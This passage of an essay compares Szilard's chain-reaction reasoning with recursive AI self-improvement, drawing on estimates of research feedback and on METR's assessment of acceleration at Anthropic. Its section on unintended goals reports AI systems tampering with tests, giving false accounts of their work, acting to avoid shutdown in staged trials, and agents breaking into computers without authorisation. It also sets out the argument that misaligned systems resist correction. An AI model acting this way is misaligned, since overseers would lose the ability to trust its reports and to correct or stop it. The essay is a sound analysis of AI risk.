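| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 24 months | 14 years |

The top row resembles a chain reaction with k above 1, and the bottom row resembles one with k below 1. But a chain reaction with k below 1 dies out, while the software in the bottom row keeps improving, only more and more slowly. Taken literally, the top row leads to infinitely many doublings within 15 years. That can't happen, so something must raise β or lower λ first, just as a bomb ends its own reaction by blowing its fuel apart.

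### A multiplication factor for research

With neutrons it is obvious what to count. For AI research, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, counts small gains in research ability. A gain helps researchers make further gains, but it also uses up some of the easy improvements. His factor is

R = (share of the gain that survives × boost to later research) / rise in difficulty

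When R is above 1, a small head start grows with each cycle of development. In the simple model, R is λ/β if none of the gain is lost, which gives 1.25 in the top row and 0.83 in the bottom one. If a third of each gain is lost, for example because human reviewers can't keep up, R in the top row falls from 1.25 to 0.83.

Burtsev concludes from this that fast progress does not show that R is above 1. A company that doubles its spending may progress faster without changing R. R can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices, because growth is slow at first.

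He also finds that a head start can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much computing power a company adds. If R is 1.25, the most it can grow in a year is a factor of 1.25², or 1.56, with a new system every six months, and 1.25⁶, or 3.8, with a new system every two months. Either way, people have months to react, unlike in a nuclear explosion.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose that each gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither company could keep the process growing alone, but with both, each gain leads to 1.1 more in total. Similarly, two lumps of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one when pushed together.

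### Estimates of the feedback

In 2025 most forecasters thought a large acceleration in AI progress was unlikely. When METR asked about the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of software), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. An influential trial the same year found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

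In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, tried to calculate whether AI research was above the threshold. They asked when progress would speed up even if nobody added human researchers or computing power. In their model this happens if

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points gained from better software > 1

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, so they set the return to research at 1. Past models suggest that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. So each point must raise research effort by at least

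1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. If all of that came with those 16 points, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9%

This makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56, so the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. The economists thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything.

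Changing one input can also push the result above the threshold. The economists list another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With nothing else changed, that makes the return to research about 2.1 and the product about 1.2. In July two of the economists had written for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose", and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. All the economists expected the gain per point to be rising.

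Anthropic's other figures are hard to interpret. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still inferred from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with an earlier model. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence.

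### What METR found in November

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose estimates recently led some forecasters to change their dates for advanced AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

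If AI did double the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that software and computing power each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour (λ = 0.5 again), so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that the true speed-up for researchers is around tenfold. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but both numbers are so rough that their agreement is weak evidence.

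*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) makes the same point using the Manhattan Project. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the bomb would still have taken more than half as long to build, because they would have had to wait for the factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium.

METR's result does not show that the factor is above 1. Anthropic was still adding computing power during the year, and the factor describes what would happen if it stopped adding more. A company can also speed up for a while without any feedback. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration came with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others, but one of the four measures Epoch checked showed no acceleration.

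The gains might also be narrow. METR's index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that this could exaggerate the real improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt could end. If training a system has two equally expensive stages and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the total cost can fall by at most half. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

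Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap" to other developers. Szilard gave much the same reason for withholding results in 1939.

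### Goals that nobody chose

Good also saw a problem of control. He wrote that his machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the usual reasons for thinking such a machine might not be docile in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as in the story of King Midas, whose food turned to gold. Staying switched on and acquiring resources will help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so a system with the wrong goal is likely to resist correction. If it has also become far more capable than people, perhaps through the feedback that Good described, their attempts to correct it will probably fail.

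AI could cause harm without malice. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), which sums up almost a decade of debate among philosophers and scientists, reports that nearly all careful accounts reject the idea of hostile machines. The danger they describe comes from machines that are indifferent to people.

By late 2026 there was evidence for the early steps of this argument. Developers and outside testers had documented systems that tampered with a test instead of doing the task, gave false accounts of what they had done and, in staged trials, acted to avoid being shut down. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were also behind several well-publicised hacking incidents. These cases show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour a developer wants.

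These trials do not show that any system has a lasting goal of its own. Testers designed many of them to provoke bad behaviour, and a system that cheats on a test may have learned only that high scores are rewarded. It is still an inference that more capable systems will consistently pursue unwanted goals, hide this from their developers and defeat attempts to stop them. Better training might remove the bad behaviour or might only teach systems to conceal it, and current evidence does not show which.

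A long argument can be doubtful and still matter. If each of five steps is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the argument has a 33% chance of being right. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 3%. These figures are invented, but they show that a person can seriously doubt every step and still give the argument a better chance than Rabi's 10%, while somebody only moderately more sceptical would give it a much lower one.

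### Objections

One objection is that AI risk has no physical basis. Szilard could rely on what physicists had already measured about neutrons, and his condition for a chain reaction was exact. Nobody has a comparable law connecting a system's test scores to its value in research, let alone to its goals. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the science of AI capabilities is in its infancy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

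There is also no agreed threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said it had not reached this point. In its filing for a stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A company could double its pace without making R exceed 1, or the reverse.

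The lack of a physical law is a less serious objection to the feedback claim than to the claim about goals. Epidemiologists use the same kind of threshold for infectious diseases without a law that gives them the number. It depends on how people behave, so they estimate it again for each outbreak. The arbitrary units of the capabilities index also matter little to the feedback claim. Cunningham and colleagues point out that stretching the scale changes two of their three numbers in opposite directions and leaves the product the same. For the claim about goals, nobody has proposed an agreed quantity to measure.

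In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth will continue, because good ideas usually get harder to find and one slow step can hold up all the others. In the simple model's terms, he doubts that λ exceeds β. This is a strong objection to Good, who gave no reason to think that λ exceeds β. It is a less complete answer to METR, which found that progress had sped up despite these obstacles, though one fast year can't show that the obstacles will stay small.

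Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the harm depends on institutions. Organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they would expect a system to prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful system would quickly gain control of something like a power grid. The argument applies less well to AI companies, which adopt their own systems almost at once, and to hacking, since nobody had authorised the agents in the 2026 incidents to enter the computers they broke into.

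The dangers of AI and nuclear weapons both depend on institutions. Physics made the bomb possible, but governments decided to build it and drop it on cities. The difference is that physicists could calculate how much energy a kilogram of uranium would release, and so roughly what one bomb could destroy, but no one can do a similar calculation for an AI system with the wrong goals.

Defenders of the comparison can point out that Szilard also lacked the decisive fact in 1933 and had much of the mechanism wrong. A gap in the evidence or a mistaken mechanism is therefore not enough to refute a warning about AI. But Szilard's case is not evidence for the warning either, since most inventors who lack the decisive fact never find it.

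### 1933, 1939 and 2026

| | Established | Still missing | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1933 | Neutrons enter nuclei easily | An element that gives out enough neutrons | Test the elements one by one |
| Chain reaction, March 1939 | Splitting uranium releases more than one neutron | A way to make a bomb small enough to carry | Measure how fast neutrons split uranium-235 |
| Feedback in AI research, late 2026 | AI speeds up AI research, at least at one company | Whether gains outrun the rising difficulty | Measure both in each new generation of systems |
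| Unintended goals, late 2026 | Systems sometimes act against their makers' intentions | Whether far more capable systems would do so persistently and escape correction | No agreed test |

The claim that AI will speed up its own development has more evidence behind it than Szilard's idea of a chain reaction had in 1933. Szilard did not know whether any element had the property he needed, whereas AI systems exist and already contribute to AI research. The claim most resembles the idea of a chain reaction when Fermi put its chances at ten per cent. Physicists then knew that uranium split but had not yet measured how many neutrons it released.

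The likeness weakens after that. Several laboratories counted the neutrons within about two months, and anyone with the right equipment could repeat the work. The best measurements of AI feedback come from one company's private records, which outsiders have seen only in part. The neutron count is also a fixed property of uranium, whereas R can differ between companies and change from one year to the next.

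The claim about goals is harder to compare with Szilard's reasoning. Evidence from real systems supports its early steps, which is more than Szilard had for beryllium. But he could say what result would prove him right, and he could have tested for it for about £2,000 without building a bomb. Testers can study current AI systems, but the claim is mainly about much more capable ones, and experimenting on those might itself be dangerous.

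People can also change R on purpose. A company that makes AI-written changes wait for human review lowers the share of each gain that survives, much as an operator slows a reactor by inserting control rods. But if a rival doesn't do the same, the company may fall behind while R for the two combined stays above 1.
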